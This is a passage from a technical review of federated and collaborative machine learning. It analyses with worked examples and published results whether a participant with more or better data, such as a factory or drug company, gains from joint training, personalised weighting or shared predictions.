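Weights based on agreement reduce the influence of participants whose updates are far from the others'. This protects the group from a single broken sensor as long as most participants are right. But if the true average life is 20 hours, the clean plant reports 20.1, and two plants with the same faulty wear limit report 22.0 and 22.2, the median is 22.0 and the clean plant loses influence as the outlier. A data-rich participant is especially exposed to this error if it is the only one with good instruments or with recordings of a particular failure.

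Explicit quality scores avoid confusing unusual data with faulty data because they are based on knowledge about the measurement, not on the model's errors. Sabella tested such scores by giving a model one for the reliability of each input column. The model could adapt freely to reliable columns, but a penalty limited changes in how it used unreliable ones. Sabella corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the data in 15 public classification datasets, either at random or in a way that depended on the values. The method ranked first in almost all comparisons. At 30% random corruption, it was 110 Elo points ahead of the same model without scores, which usually means winning about 65% of direct comparisons. It also needed about a tenth of the computing time of one automatic repair method and a seventeenth of that of another. When the corruption depended on the values, the second repair method gave worse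 results than no repair.

These results favour using quality information over trying to repair the data, but they probably overstate what a group of factories could achieve. Sabella calculated the scores from the corruption itself, so they were exactly right, whereas a plant's own records of its sensors will be partly wrong. All the data were also in one place. Most plants would differ from other participants in both data quality and conditions, a combination Sabella describes as severely understudied. For the participant with the cleanest data, calculations like those above are therefore still a better guide than experiments.

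Sabella also proposes using quality information to choose the averaging method itself. Each participant would send a profile of its data, and a trained predictor would select the method likely to work best for the group. Earlier comparisons partly support the idea, since no method performed best under every kind of difference between participants. The predictor still needs testing on larger samples and on new participants.

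### Combining findings instead of models

Organisations that want to know why a fault occurs can exchange findings instead of model updates. In federated causal discovery, each participant looks for causes and effects in its own data, for example whether coolant temperature influences scrap, and a coordinator combines the results. Researchers at Constructor University and the University of Genoa, led by Widyasmoro Priatmojo and supervised by Hendro Wicaksono, applied this approach to sources of unequal quality in a study in *Expert Systems with Applications*. According to idw's *AI across borders* (2026), each organisation sends a summary of the factors that appear connected, with the evidence for each connection. Because the sources can differ in volume, completeness and accuracy, the researchers compared several ways of combining the summaries. Manufacturing is one of the intended uses,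 for instance where two companies have related production failures under very different conditions.

The choice between such methods can determine whether a data-rich participant gains. In 2024, Guo, Yi and colleagues described two of them, majority voting and weighted aggregation. Suppose one plant has 200 samples and two others have 20 each, and coolant temperature and scrap have a true correlation of 0.3. Each plant reports a link if its correlation is significant at the 5% level. The large plant finds the link 99% of the time and a small plant 25% of the time. The table gives the chance that the group reports this real link, and the chance that it reports a false link that appears only in the large plant's data because that plant doesn't record a common cause, such as hardness.

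| | Large plant alone | Majority vote of three | Weighted by number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real link | 99% | 43% | 99.7% |
| False link, seen only by the large plant | 99% | 10% | 98% |

Voting treats the small plants' failure to find a link as evidence against it, so the large plant would be much better off trusting its own analysis. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods built on such statistical tests are sensitive to small samples. Weighting by size solves that problem but reproduces the large plant's mistake almost every time, while voting usually corrects it. A plant that has a lot of data but incomplete records could therefore gain most from small partners who measured what it left out, as long as the method does not let sample counts outweigh them. One way is to weight each participant's update by the reliability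 of its data, as in *Federated Causal Discovery from Interventions* (Abyaneh, Scherrer and colleagues, 2022).

A single reliability score for each participant can still be too coarse. Suppose plants A and B each have 50 samples on two kinds of wear. A measures flank wear with s² = 10 and adhesion with s² = 90, and B the reverse. Such a score rates the plants equally and so gives them equal weights, which raises A's error on flank wear from 0.20 to 0.50 and lowers its error on adhesion from 1.80 to 0.50. Separate precision weights for each kind of wear bring both errors down to 0.18, so A gains even on flank wear, where its own data were already good. *Federated Causal Structure Learning with Non-identical Variable Sets* applies the same idea to causal links by evaluating the importance of each learned relationship, because a hospital, for example, may have the best data on its own speciality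 and weak data on everything else.

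## Joint training that gives each participant its own model

Better weights make a joint model more accurate, but every participant still receives the same model, which can leave a data-rich participant worse off than if it had trained alone. In the example with 40, 10 and 10 samples and b² = 0.6, the large plant's error was 0.250 alone and 0.267 in the pool, because size weighting gave each small plant a weight of 1/6, which was too much for the large plant. The plants can avoid this problem if they exchange their averages and each combines them in its own way. Each then has a personalised model, which participants train jointly but adjust to a single participant's conditions.

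### Choosing one's own weights

Donahue and Kleinberg also worked out the error for this case. If plant j gives weight v_i to plant i's average, and all the weights including its own add up to one, its expected squared error is

s²·Σ_i v_i²/n_i + b²·[Σ_{i≠j} v_i² + (Σ_{i≠j} v_i)²]

Suppose the large plant gives weight v to each small plant and keeps 1 − 2v for itself. Its error is then

0.25·(1 − 2v)² + 2v² + 0.6·(2v² + 4v²) = 0.25 − v + 6.6v²

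The error is lowest, at 0.212, when v = 1/13.2, or about 0.076. The large plant does better than it would alone at any weight below about 0.15, so the pool's weight of 0.167 was only slightly too high.

| Arrangement at b² = 0.6 | Large plant | Each small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant alone | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| All three use one joint estimate | 0.267 | 0.867 |
| Only the small plants pool | 0.250 | 0.800 |
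| Each plant blends the joint estimate with its own | 0.212 | 0.547 |
| Each plant sets a separate weight for every other plant | 0.212 | 0.536 |

The small plants gain far more than the large one. Each weights its own average at 0.54, the large plant's at 0.30 and the other small plant's at 0.16.

In this model, a participant that chooses the best weights always has a lower expected error than its local error, s²/n_j. If it moves a tiny weight ε from its own average to a partner's, its noise term falls by 2ε·s²/n_j, while all other changes are proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, its total error therefore falls, however much the partner's conditions differ. Since anyone can give a newcomer zero weight, nobody prefers a smaller group, and the group of everyone is core stable.

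Blending one joint model with the local one does not have this last property. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with three participants of 30 samples each and one of 300, where s² = 10 and b² = 1. With blending, the small participants have an error of 0.280 if the large one takes part and 0.278 if it doesn't, so they would leave it out. When it takes part, its data has a 77% share in the joint estimate, and the small participants cannot reduce that share without also reducing each other's. If they can weight each participant's data separately, their error with the large one falls to 0.269.

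In that example, the large participant's own error falls by only about 2%, from 0.0333 to 0.0325. Free weights raise the limit on a data-rich participant's gain, but the limit still shrinks as its data grow. Even with unlimited partners whose measurements are perfect, its error can fall by at most the fraction s²/(s² + n·b²). At b² = 0.25, this limit is 50% for a plant with 40 samples, 9% for one with 400 and 1% for one with 4,000, compared with 25%, 2.5% and 0.25% for a single joint model.

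The large plant must know s² and b² to calculate the weights, but it can still gain with a fairly inaccurate value of b². If it overestimates b², it gives its partners too little weight and misses part of the gain. If it underestimates b², it loses only when its estimate is below 0.05, a twelfth of the true value. However, three plants provide little evidence about b². Because b² describes the typical difference between plants, it does not show which partner is unlike the others.

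### Learning the weights from data

A participant can estimate each partner's difference during training. Kiselman and Levy (2026), in *SP-CACW*, let one participant send its current model to all the others in every step. Each returns a gradient, the direction in which it would change the model to fit its own data. The participant keeps a running average of the gap between each partner's gradient and its own, which estimates that partner's bias. The best weight for partner i then has the form

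max(0, (λ − C₁·bias_i²)/(2C₂·σ_i²))

where σ_i² is the noise in the partner's gradients, λ makes the weights add up to one, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the training steps. More noise lowers a partner's weight gradually, but bias above a threshold sets it to zero. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model no weight is ever exactly zero, because participants there know nothing about individual partners.

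Kiselman and Levy consider a participant that is one of n₀ working under identical conditions, while the rest work under different ones. They prove an upper bound on its error proportional to 1/√(n₀T) after T steps, compared with 1/√T for training alone, so with nine such participants the bound is a third as large. In their tests on images and on text from Shakespeare's plays, the method did as well as or better than other personalised methods. The proof assumes fresh samples in every step, so it does not show what a plant with a large, fixed stock of recordings would gain. The plant would also reveal its current model to every partner in every step.

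*Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet, 2026) starts from fixed datasets of different sizes. Each participant summarises its data as a long list of averages, and the method looks for the mixture of everyone's data whose averages are closest to those of the target participant's true conditions. The averages of the target's own sample lie at a typical squared distance of (total variance)/n from the true ones, which corresponds to s²/n in the lifetime example. If the mixture is no closer, local training is preferable.

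This method doesn't need b² in advance. It relies on the fact that, when there are many averages, checking whether two participants' lists are close is easier than estimating either list precisely. Estimation errors add up across the list, so they grow in proportion to its length, while the uncertainty about the distance between two lists grows only with the square root of the length. Fermanian and colleagues prove that the weights they learn this way can improve on local training. The proof covers only losses that the averages can represent, as in linear regression, so it excludes many neural networks. A data-rich participant gives away its list of averages as well as contributing to the training.

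### Shared layers and local fine-tuning

Participants can personalise a neural network more simply by sharing only part of it. The first layers turn raw signals into features, and the last layer turns the features into a prediction. Participants average the first layers as in federated averaging, while each trains its own private output layer. A plant can then predict wear while its partner predicts scrap. A private output layer can also keep some data faults from spreading to other participants. If one plant records every lifetime an hour too short, its output layer can absorb the offset.

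Suppose wear depends on 30 sensor readings, but only through three combinations of them that are the same at every plant. Once the shared layers have learned these combinations, each plant has three coefficients to estimate instead of 30. By the regression formula, the error of a plant with 40 samples falls from 3.3·s² to 0.083·s². For a plant with 4,000 samples, it falls from 0.0076·s² to 0.00075·s², a tenfold improvement on an error that was already small. If the large plant also needs a fourth combination that no other plant uses, the shared layers may not contain it, and the plant's output layer can't make up for this, however many samples the plant has. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that ten drug companies used this kind of training in a joint project and each improved its own models overall.

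With local fine-tuning, participants first train a joint model, and each then continues training it on its own data. In the lifetime example, fine-tuning is a form of blending. If each training step moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the plant's own average, the joint estimate keeps a weight of 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on. The large plant does best when the joint estimate has a weight of 0.45, which it reaches after seven or eight steps. One step already brings its error just below the 0.250 of its local model. After very many steps the plant is back at its local model and has gained nothing from the others. In practice a plant has to find the right number of steps on held-out data, which is hard when the differences in error are small.

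Fine-tuning requires nothing from the partners beyond the joint model, and the fine-tuned model stays at the plant. But the plant has already contributed updates computed from all its data to the joint model, so it shares as much as in ordinary federated averaging.

### Grouping similar participants

Participants can also split into groups with similar conditions and train one model per group. Suppose most of the variance of 0.6 between plants comes from machine type, and the variance between plants with the same type is only b² = 0.1. If all three plants in the example use the same type, the large plant's error in the pool is 0.183 and each small plant's is 0.283. All three do better than with free weights at b² = 0.6, because they also know that their conditions are alike.

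Finding the groups is difficult. Fermanian and colleagues point out that these methods assume a fixed number of groups and can fail if the real structure is different. Kiselman and Levy compare their limit with one for an earlier grouping method, which contains an extra term for how clearly the groups differ. When the gap between groups is only about as large as the gradient noise, this term makes the earlier method's limit as large as the limit for training alone, even in a big group. A data-rich plant with unusual machines may also end up in a group of one.

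### Sharing predictions

Drug companies have tested distillation, in which participants exchange predictions on common reference cases, using software from Lhasa Limited, a non-profit that works on chemical safety. Each company trains a "teacher" model on its own laboratory results and uses it to label more than 300,000 public molecules that nobody has tested. Lhasa combines the labels and trains a "student" model on the most certain ones. A company can also add the combined labels to its own data.

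Thierry Hanser and colleagues described the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, after trials with public data and with eight drug companies. Lhasa Limited's *Advancing Drug Discovery Through Federated Learning* reports that sharing improved accuracy and let the models make reliable predictions for a wider range of molecules. It leaves applying the shared knowledge to each partner's own compounds to the next phase of research, but a company needs those results to decide whether to join.

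An eight-company test shows how unevenly companies can benefit. The models predicted whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells that drugs should leave alone. They were scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. According to Lhasa Limited's *Anticipating and mitigating adverse drug reactions through machine learning* (2023), the student scored 0.546, while the companies' own models, the teachers, scored between 0.270 and 0.539, with a mean of 0.396. The weakest company could therefore double its score, while the strongest gained 0.007 and gave its rivals a model as good as its own. In line with this result, Lhasa Limited's *From Private Data to Shared Knowledge* (2023) predicts that a student will beat the average teacher.

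Guha and colleagues found a similar pattern with 11 drug companies, which labelled about 133,000 compounds for how widely each spreads through a rat's body. The student's typical error was 0.51, while the companies' own models had errors from 0.47 to 0.61, so the student was less accurate than the best company's model.

A data-rich company can still gain if it combines the student model with its own data. Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger (2023), in *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, tested this at Roche, one of seven companies in a trial of Lhasa's software. Roche had between 2,285 and 3,811 training compounds for each of five biological targets, and the models were tested on compounds it measured later, from 2020 on. The best Lhasa model was usually a neural network trained on the combined labels and then fine-tuned on Roche's data. The best Lhasa model beat Roche's in-house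 model on two targets and did worse on two others, scoring 0.60 against 0.68 on one of them. On the fifth they were about equal, and an in-house model trained on both Roche's data and the combined labels was 0.03 ahead.

Bassani and colleagues conclude that the shared models mostly did not outperform Roche's own. The comparison favoured Lhasa's models by scoring them only on molecules within their reliable range, but the trial's rules prevented any tuning of their settings. For every target, adding the combined labels to Roche's data increased the share of test molecules within the reliable range. This fits the earlier argument that a data-rich participant has most to gain on conditions it has rarely seen. The team also expects small and medium-sized companies to benefit more.

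Weighting everyone's predictions equally wastes the knowledge of the best-informed participant. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) proposes setting the weights for each example, so that participants count for more on the kinds of cases they know well. In every round, each participant also decides how much to rely on the group's predictions and how much on its own data. With such weights, a plant that has the only recordings of a bearing failure could have the most influence on predictions about that fault and rely on other plants' predictions for other faults.

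### Learning from a weaker model

The drug companies' results might suggest that the best participant has nothing to learn from the rest. That depends on whether the others make the same mistakes. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the stronger model's errors, σ₂ that of the weaker one's, and ρ the correlation between them. Giving the weaker model a small weight lowers the stronger one's error whenever

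ρ < σ₁/σ₂

If the two participants' squared errors are 0.25 and 1.00, the ratio of their square roots is 0.5, so the stronger participant gains unless the correlation between the errors exceeds 0.5.

Models with similar scores can make different mistakes. *Corroborative Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that extract relations between people, places and organisations from text. Their scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but each is right on hundreds of examples that the other gets wrong (636 for one model and 618 for the other). Choosing the right model for every example would score 7.3 points more than the better model alone. This is an upper limit, because no real method always knows which model is right.

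The method lets each model keep its own predictions and adjust them on its own training data. It then checks how well the partner's internal features predict each adjustment on held-out examples, and shrinks the adjustments they predict poorly. Across 36 pairs of models and six language tasks, the method beat separately trained models of equal capacity on every task, and most models gained from most partners.

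Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens to the stronger partner when the gap is wide. Two language models practised on the same 7,500 mathematics questions, a program checked their answers, and each model learned from both sets of answers. These are the average shares of correct answers on seven tests:

| Training | Weaker model | Stronger model |
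|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.635 | 0.789 |
| Alone, with twice as many answers | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| Sharing answers without correction | 0.583 | 0.691 |
| Sharing answers with correction | 0.755 | 0.818 |

Without correction, the stronger model ended up well below its starting point. The corrections adjust for the difference in ability between the models, reduce the influence of the weaker model's answers and give still less weight to answers that the learning model would be unlikely to produce itself. With them, the stronger model gained about two percentage points over training alone, and the weaker one gained more than six. The experiment does not quite match a data-rich factory's situation, because both models had the same questions and a program that could check the answers. A plant that wanted to learn from a partner's wear predictions in this way would need a similar way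 to check them, such as later measurements under a microscope.

### Constraining the joint model so that nobody loses

A group may still want one common model because it is simpler to maintain. It can then choose weights that make the arrangement individually rational, meaning that every participant does at least as well as it would alone. In the example with b² = 0.6, if each small plant has a weight of 0.13 in the joint estimate instead of 0.167, the large plant's error is 0.232 and each small plant's is 0.964, so all three do better than alone. Any weight between about 0.12 and 0.15 has this effect. However, the small plants would do even better as a pair without the large plant, so they have a reason to leave.

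The server does not know the participants' errors, so it has to learn what each of them needs. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, propose the following procedure for each round:

1. The server sends out the joint model and tells each participant the weight of its last update.
2. Each participant runs a "rationality check", comparing the joint model with its own current model on held-out data. If the joint model is more accurate, the participant continues from it and sends an update. Otherwise it continues from its own model and sends none, and the server reuses its last update.
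3. Since the participant knows its weight, it can subtract its own contribution from the joint model and test how accurate the model would be if its weight were different. It fits a curve to the results and sends the server the three coefficients, along with the lowest accuracy it would accept.
4. The server looks for weights that give everyone at least that accuracy. If there are none, it makes the shortfalls as small as possible.

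Because of the fourth step, the method does not guarantee an individually rational model. A participant's protection is its right to refuse the joint model in the second step, and the weights make refusal less frequent.

Yashwanth and colleagues tested the procedure on image classification, with the images divided unevenly among participants. When ordinary federated averaging included the rationality check, training collapsed. The first joint model averaged very different local models and was worse than most of them, so participants rejected it and the next one had fewer updates to build on. On a set of ten image classes, about 11% of participants took part in each round and the joint model's accuracy was 16.6%, not much better than guessing. With the adjusted weights, participation was 53% and accuracy was 66.9%. Requiring everyone to take part in the first five rounds of federated averaging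 raised its accuracy to 47.7%. In another test, with 100 classes and a more even division of images, this remedy came within 1.2 percentage points of the accuracy reached with the adjusted weights.

The server also plans several sets of weights at a time and uses their average. Compared with planning a single set, this increased participation from 29% to 53% in the ten-class test, but accuracy only from 63.8% to 66.9%. Why averaging helps is not obvious, since the server could have chosen the averaged weights directly. An additional rule, which applies only when there are several sets and keeps the weights more even, may explain it.

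These results are good for the group as a whole, but they give little information about its data-rich members. The accuracy figures measure the joint model rather than each participant's gain, and nearly half of the participants still refused that model in a typical round. The procedure also relies on participants reporting honestly what they would accept. The rationality check compares the joint model with a participant's current model, which may come from earlier joint rounds. To measure its gain from joining, a data-rich participant would have to train a purely local model as well and compare the joint model with it.

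## What factories and machines measured

Few manufacturing studies compare the joint model with one trained only on each participant's own data. Many report a single average for the whole group, and many create their participants by dividing one dataset. Both practices are reasonable for testing a training method, but they make it hard to see what happened to the unit with the most or best data. Where the published figures allow a comparison, that unit usually gained little, and in one experiment it lost a lot.

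### The 2023 comparison on four datasets

In *Federated Learning for Predictive Maintenance and Quality Inspection in Industrial Applications*, Pruckovskaja, Weissenfeld and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to recognise failures or defective products in four datasets. These cover simulated machine records, faults in Scania trucks, hard drives in data centres, and gearbox parts made by the manufacturer STIWA. The machine, truck and hard-drive data are single collections, so the researchers divided each among 3 to 30 simulated participants, either evenly at random, in unequal amounts, or so that each participant received a different kind of record. They rated the models with an F-score, which combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model.

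The even split of the 381,000 hard-drive records shows the effect of size most clearly. Each participant has the same amount of data, so the average describes a typical participant fairly well.

| Participants | Records each | Local models | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 127,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 38,100 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19,050 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

A model trained on all the records scored 0.73. A participant with a third of the records could reach that score alone, so it had almost nothing to gain from collaborating, as the pooling formula predicts.

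The average is much less informative when participants hold unequal amounts of data. Ten such participants averaged 0.70 training alone and 0.76 training together. Under the random rule that set their shares, the largest of ten participants typically holds about 29% of the data and the smallest about 1%. The largest would have about 110,000 records, nearly as many as each participant in the three-way split, where joint training added only 0.01. Most of the average gain therefore probably went to smaller participants, and the average could have been just as high even if joint training had lowered the largest participant's score.

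Differences in conditions mattered more in the machine data. With five participants and a random split, joint training raised the score from 0.89 to 0.93. The researchers also sorted the records by the combination of measurements that varied most and gave each participant a different kind of record. The participants' conditions then hardly overlapped, and the joint model scored 0.74 while the local models scored 0.92. Plants that make similar products probably differ less than this.

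The same kind of split did no harm in the truck data, where local and joint models both scored 0.99. Pruckovskaja (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of federated learning algorithms*, a thesis on the same experiments, also calculated maintenance costs, counting 10 for an unnecessary check and 500 for a missed fault. With ten participants, the cost was 4,960 with local models and 2,450 with the joint model, about half as much despite the same rounded score.

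Only the gearbox data came with natural participants, four variants of one product that stand in for plants making similar goods. Each variant has 807 to 1,198 parts. The local models and the joint model both scored 0.63, while a model trained on the pooled data scored 0.70. Costs were almost equal, at 2,485 for local models, 2,500 for the joint model and 2,465 for pooling. Some variants lack some of the 138 measurements, and one variant's data differ greatly from the rest, which may explain why joint training did not help. Pruckovskaja suggests combining local and federated training in such a case.

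The study's fairness measure allows a rough estimate of how much the variants' scores differ around their average of 0.63. The measure is the entropy of the four scores, which has a maximum of 2 when all are equal. For federated averaging it was 1.98, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10, so one variant could score 0.53 with the joint model and another 0.73. Without each variant's local score, we cannot tell which variants gained from the joint model.

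The local models in these experiments were also at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the network designs that worked best on pooled data and used them for every participant. A participant with a twentieth of the hard-drive records therefore trained a network designed for the whole collection. Even the pooled truck model had a cost of 16,550, compared with 10,000 to 11,500 for the best models published elsewhere. A company with good data would choose a model suited to that data, which would raise the baseline and reduce its gain from joining.

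### Engines with few recorded failures

A company needs records of failed machines to predict how long a machine will keep running, but it usually has few. Yang, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling*, divided simulated NASA records of aircraft engines among ten participants, who jointly trained a model of each engine's risk of failure. Each of the four sets of records contains 100 to 260 training engines, so participants had 10 to 26 each on average. On all four sets, the joint model did better than the ten local models did on average.

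The ten local models varied widely in quality. The average is a fair guide to what joining would bring a participant that does not know how good its own data are, but one that knows it has the best data needs a comparison with the best local model, which the average does not provide.

*Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (Hu and Fang, 2026) presents a personalised method in which each unit fits its own equation for the time to failure, and a server makes the equations of similar units more alike. In one simulation, three units had 25, 10 and 5 records of failed machines. The table gives each unit's median error relative to the true failure time.

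| Failures on record | Local model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.411 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 0.521 |

The mean of the three errors falls by 97%, from 9.44 to 0.31, but the error of the unit with the most data falls by less than 2%. Reporting only the mean would hide how little that unit gains. Much of its remaining error probably comes from random variation in failure times, which more data would not remove.

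In another simulation, 20 units had between 50 and 240 failures each, and the personalised method gave all of them an error of about 4%. Hu and Fang present this as a benefit for the smaller units, but the unit with 240 failures predicted no better than the one with 50. The simulation had no local baseline, so it doesn't show whether the largest unit gained or lost by collaborating. In a separate run, units training alone on only 15 failures had a median error of 3.64%. If the two simulations are comparable, the largest unit could have matched the personalised model by itself.

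Hu and Fang also used 100 of the NASA engines. They assigned the engines with compressor faults to units 1 and 2 and the engines with fan faults to units 3 and 4. Each unit trained on 9 to 11 engines, so none was data-rich.

| Unit | Local model | Single joint model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compressor) | 0.445 | 0.485 | 0.197 |
| 2 (compressor) | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.159 |
| 3 (fan) | 0.582 | 0.282 | 0.157 |
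| 4 (fan) | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.155 |

The single joint model helped only unit 3. For the others, the mismatch between the two kinds of fault cancelled the benefit of four times as much data. Every unit gained from the personalised method, including unit 2, which had the best local model and cut its error by 45%. Units 1 and 2 had the same number of engines, the same kind of fault and the same test engines, yet their local errors were 0.445 and 0.291. With so few engines, chance strongly affects even medians over 30 repetitions, so a good local result does not show that a unit has better data.

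### Two plants with different photographs

The clearest loss for a unit with a good local model comes from visual inspection. *FedTR* (Sathiamoorthy, Huai and colleagues, 2026; first conference version 2024), a study by HP and Nanyang Technological University, trained models to find and read the text on ink-cartridge labels. Plant 1 had 377 photographs of whole cartridges, a few taken at an angle. Plant 2 had 400 photographs of the label alone, all taken from above. The plants had similar amounts of data, but plant 2's photographs were much easier to learn from. The table gives F-scores for finding the text, and each column uses photographs from one plant only.

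| Model | On plant 1's photographs | On plant 2's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 alone | 0.692 | 0.472 |
| Plant 2 alone | 0.147 | 0.907 |
| Federated averaging | 0.653 | 0.719 |
| Pooled photographs | 0.686 | 0.715 |

Plant 2's score fell from 0.907 to 0.719, and plant 1's fell slightly. Training on the pooled photographs gave plant 2 no better result, so federated averaging did not cause the drop. A single model of this kind did not suit both sorts of photograph.

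The pooling formula predicts that two participants either both gain or both lose, and here both plants lost. But the formula also predicts equal losses for participants with the same number of samples, and plant 2 lost almost five times as much as plant 1. The comparison is rough because the formula describes squared error and the plants' losses are in F-score. The pattern is closer to the example of the clean and the noisy plant, in which equal treatment hurts the participant with the better data more.

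Sathiamoorthy and colleagues stress that the joint model is more robust, because it beats each plant's own model on the other plant's photographs. This would matter to a company planning to move products or cameras between plants. But they also aimed for a joint model at least as good as each plant's own, and they did not achieve this for finding text. If plant 2 only needs to inspect its own cartridges, it should train alone or keep a personalised model.

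When three simulated plants split the photographs of whole cartridges, about 100 each, joint training helped. One plant scored 0.686 alone, and the joint model scored 0.718 or 0.726, depending on the type of model. Part of this gain may be chance, because what appears to be the same training on the whole set scored 0.701 in one experiment and 0.692 in the other.

Joint training hardly changed how accurately the models read the text. In the two-plant experiment, accuracy went from 99.3% to 98.9% at plant 1 and from 99.6% to 99.7% at plant 2. All the models had started from one that was trained on 858,750 artificial images and could already read at least 95% of the words. A good public model thus reduces what partners can add, because even a plant with few photographs starts with a good local model.

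### Where a better-supplied plant gained and lost on tool wear

A data-rich participant should gain most on conditions it has rarely seen. The tool-wear experiment by Khan and colleagues partly contradicts this. Plant A, which had the most tools, gained overall but not on every type of wear. Its average errors in micrometres were:

| Type of wear | Sensors, A alone | Sensors, joint | Images, A alone | Images, joint |
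|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank wear | 13.67 | 12.50 | 28.15 | 14.05 |
| Flank wear with adhesion | 30.27 | 22.96 | 34.58 | 36.00 |
| Adhesion alone | 56.26 | 70.75 | 39.17 | 26.73 |

Joint training cut A's error on adhesion by about a third with images but raised it by a quarter with sensors. Adhesion was rare, so the other plants' recordings should have helped most there. Khan and colleagues explain that adhesion is visible on the cutting edge but may leave no consistent trace in force or vibration signals. More recordings of a rare condition therefore help only if the measurements contain information about it. The rare types had few test cases, so the differences in the lower two rows may not be reliable.

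Besides the recordings, Plant A's sensor model received the type of wear and the previous wear value, which may explain why the other plants could add so little. Wear builds up gradually, so the previous value is already a good estimate of the next one. A plant that doesn't measure wear regularly would not have this value and might gain more from joining.

### Chemical plants and circuit boards

The largest reported gain for a unit that already had the best local model comes from the chemical industry. Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization*, describe three plants that jointly trained a model to predict results such as product yield from sensor readings. They tested it on each plant's own data and report these mean squared errors:

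| Plant | Alone | Federated averaging | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.2 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
| B | 165.7 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| C | 83.6 | 41.8 | 66.7 |

Plant A had the lowest local error, and the joint model still reduced it by 63%. If this result holds, a comparatively strong plant can gain a great deal. However, the paper gives no sample counts, so A may not have had the most data. The joint model also beat pooled training at every plant, by a wide margin at C. Pooling normally does at least as well, so the researchers may not have trained the comparison models properly.

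The paper also contradicts itself. One passage leaves the numerical comparison for future work, "once real process data training is completed", but the next part presents the numbers. The acknowledgement thanks one partner for data from a single production facility, although the paper describes an experiment with three separate plants.

The pooling formula gives a further reason for caution. If three plants are identical and their local errors come only from a lack of data, the inverses of those errors add up:

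1/78.2 + 1/165.7 + 1/83.6 = 1/32.5

Such plants would all reach an error of about 32.5 together. The joint model's average error over the three plants was 35.6, close to this limit. Plants with different equipment, raw materials and control policies should have fallen further short of it. The figures look more like those of one process divided into three parts, though this does not prove that the data came from one plant.

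Siemens and Katulu's *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023) describes real factories, though both firms sell the technology. At Siemens's circuit board factories in Erlangen and Amberg, an optical inspection machine flagged too many good soldered boards and missed some faulty ones. The two factories trained a joint model that uses data from the whole production line to correct these mistakes. The companies report that the F-score rose from 84% to 98% in operation and the share of faults caught from 77% to 95%, and that both factories saved on manual inspection.

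The account gives no separate figures for each factory and none for a factory that trained alone. The 84% appears to be the joint model's initial score, so the increase measures progress over time, which could come from later tuning or new data as well as from cooperation. It therefore doesn't show whether the factory with more data gained from the other.

Before the project, the factories used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, so this was their real alternative to the joint model. Siemens and Katulu considered it incompatible with federated learning and replaced it with a neural network. Decision trees often do well on tabular process data, so a factory should compare the joint model with its existing tree model, not only with a neural network trained alone. The companies say the old model had to be adjusted separately for each board variant, line and site. A joint model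 that works on new variants could be worth having even if it were no more accurate on familiar boards.

### Tests on a unit's own later production

The experiments differ in how they obtained their units and what they tested them on, and both differences affect what the operator of a data-rich unit can conclude from them.

| Study | Source of the units | Test data | Results for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
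| Khan and colleagues | One dataset, divided by tool | Three tools that no unit had | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | One simulated dataset, divided by engine | The same engines for all | Only the spread of local scores |
| Hu and Fang, engines | One simulated dataset, divided by fault | Engines with the unit's own fault | Yes |
| Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, two plants | Two sets of photographs from one company | The unit's own photographs | Yes |
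| Pruckovskaja and colleagues, gearboxes | Four variants of one product | Each variant's own parts | Average only |
| Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut | Three plants, as described | Each plant's own data | Yes |
| Siemens and Katulu | Two factories of one company | Boards in operation | No |

If one dataset is divided at random, the units share the same machines and measuring methods, so there is almost no mismatch between them and joint training looks better than it would between real plants. Sorting the records into distinct kinds exaggerates the mismatch and makes joint training look worse than it would between real plants. A common test set can also favour the joint model. In the cartridge experiment, testing on both plants' photographs together would have favoured it, although each plant's own model did better on that plant's photographs.

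The more reliable of these results indicate that a data-rich unit that can already train a good model gains little from partners with similar conditions, which matches the theory of size. They also indicate that such a unit can lose heavily under a single joint model if its partners' data differ from its own, even if the partners' data are good. There is less evidence that personalised models remove this risk. No unit in Hu and Fang's study lost by using them, but the unit with the most data gained almost nothing.

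None of these experiments included a unit with hundreds of times more data than its partners, as a large manufacturer would have in a group of small suppliers. None varied the accuracy of sensors or labels while keeping the machines the same, so the predictions about data quality remain untested in manufacturing. None gave a small unit the only recordings of a fault that a large unit needs to recognise, which is where theory expects a data-rich unit to gain most. The experiments also didn't involve independent companies, except perhaps in the chemical study. *Maximizing Model Generalization for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2023) comes closest to the position of an established group. It cites a study of additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in which joint training improved the detection of defects in images enough to give existing federations a reason to admit newcomers. A data-rich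 member would also want to know whether its own model improved.

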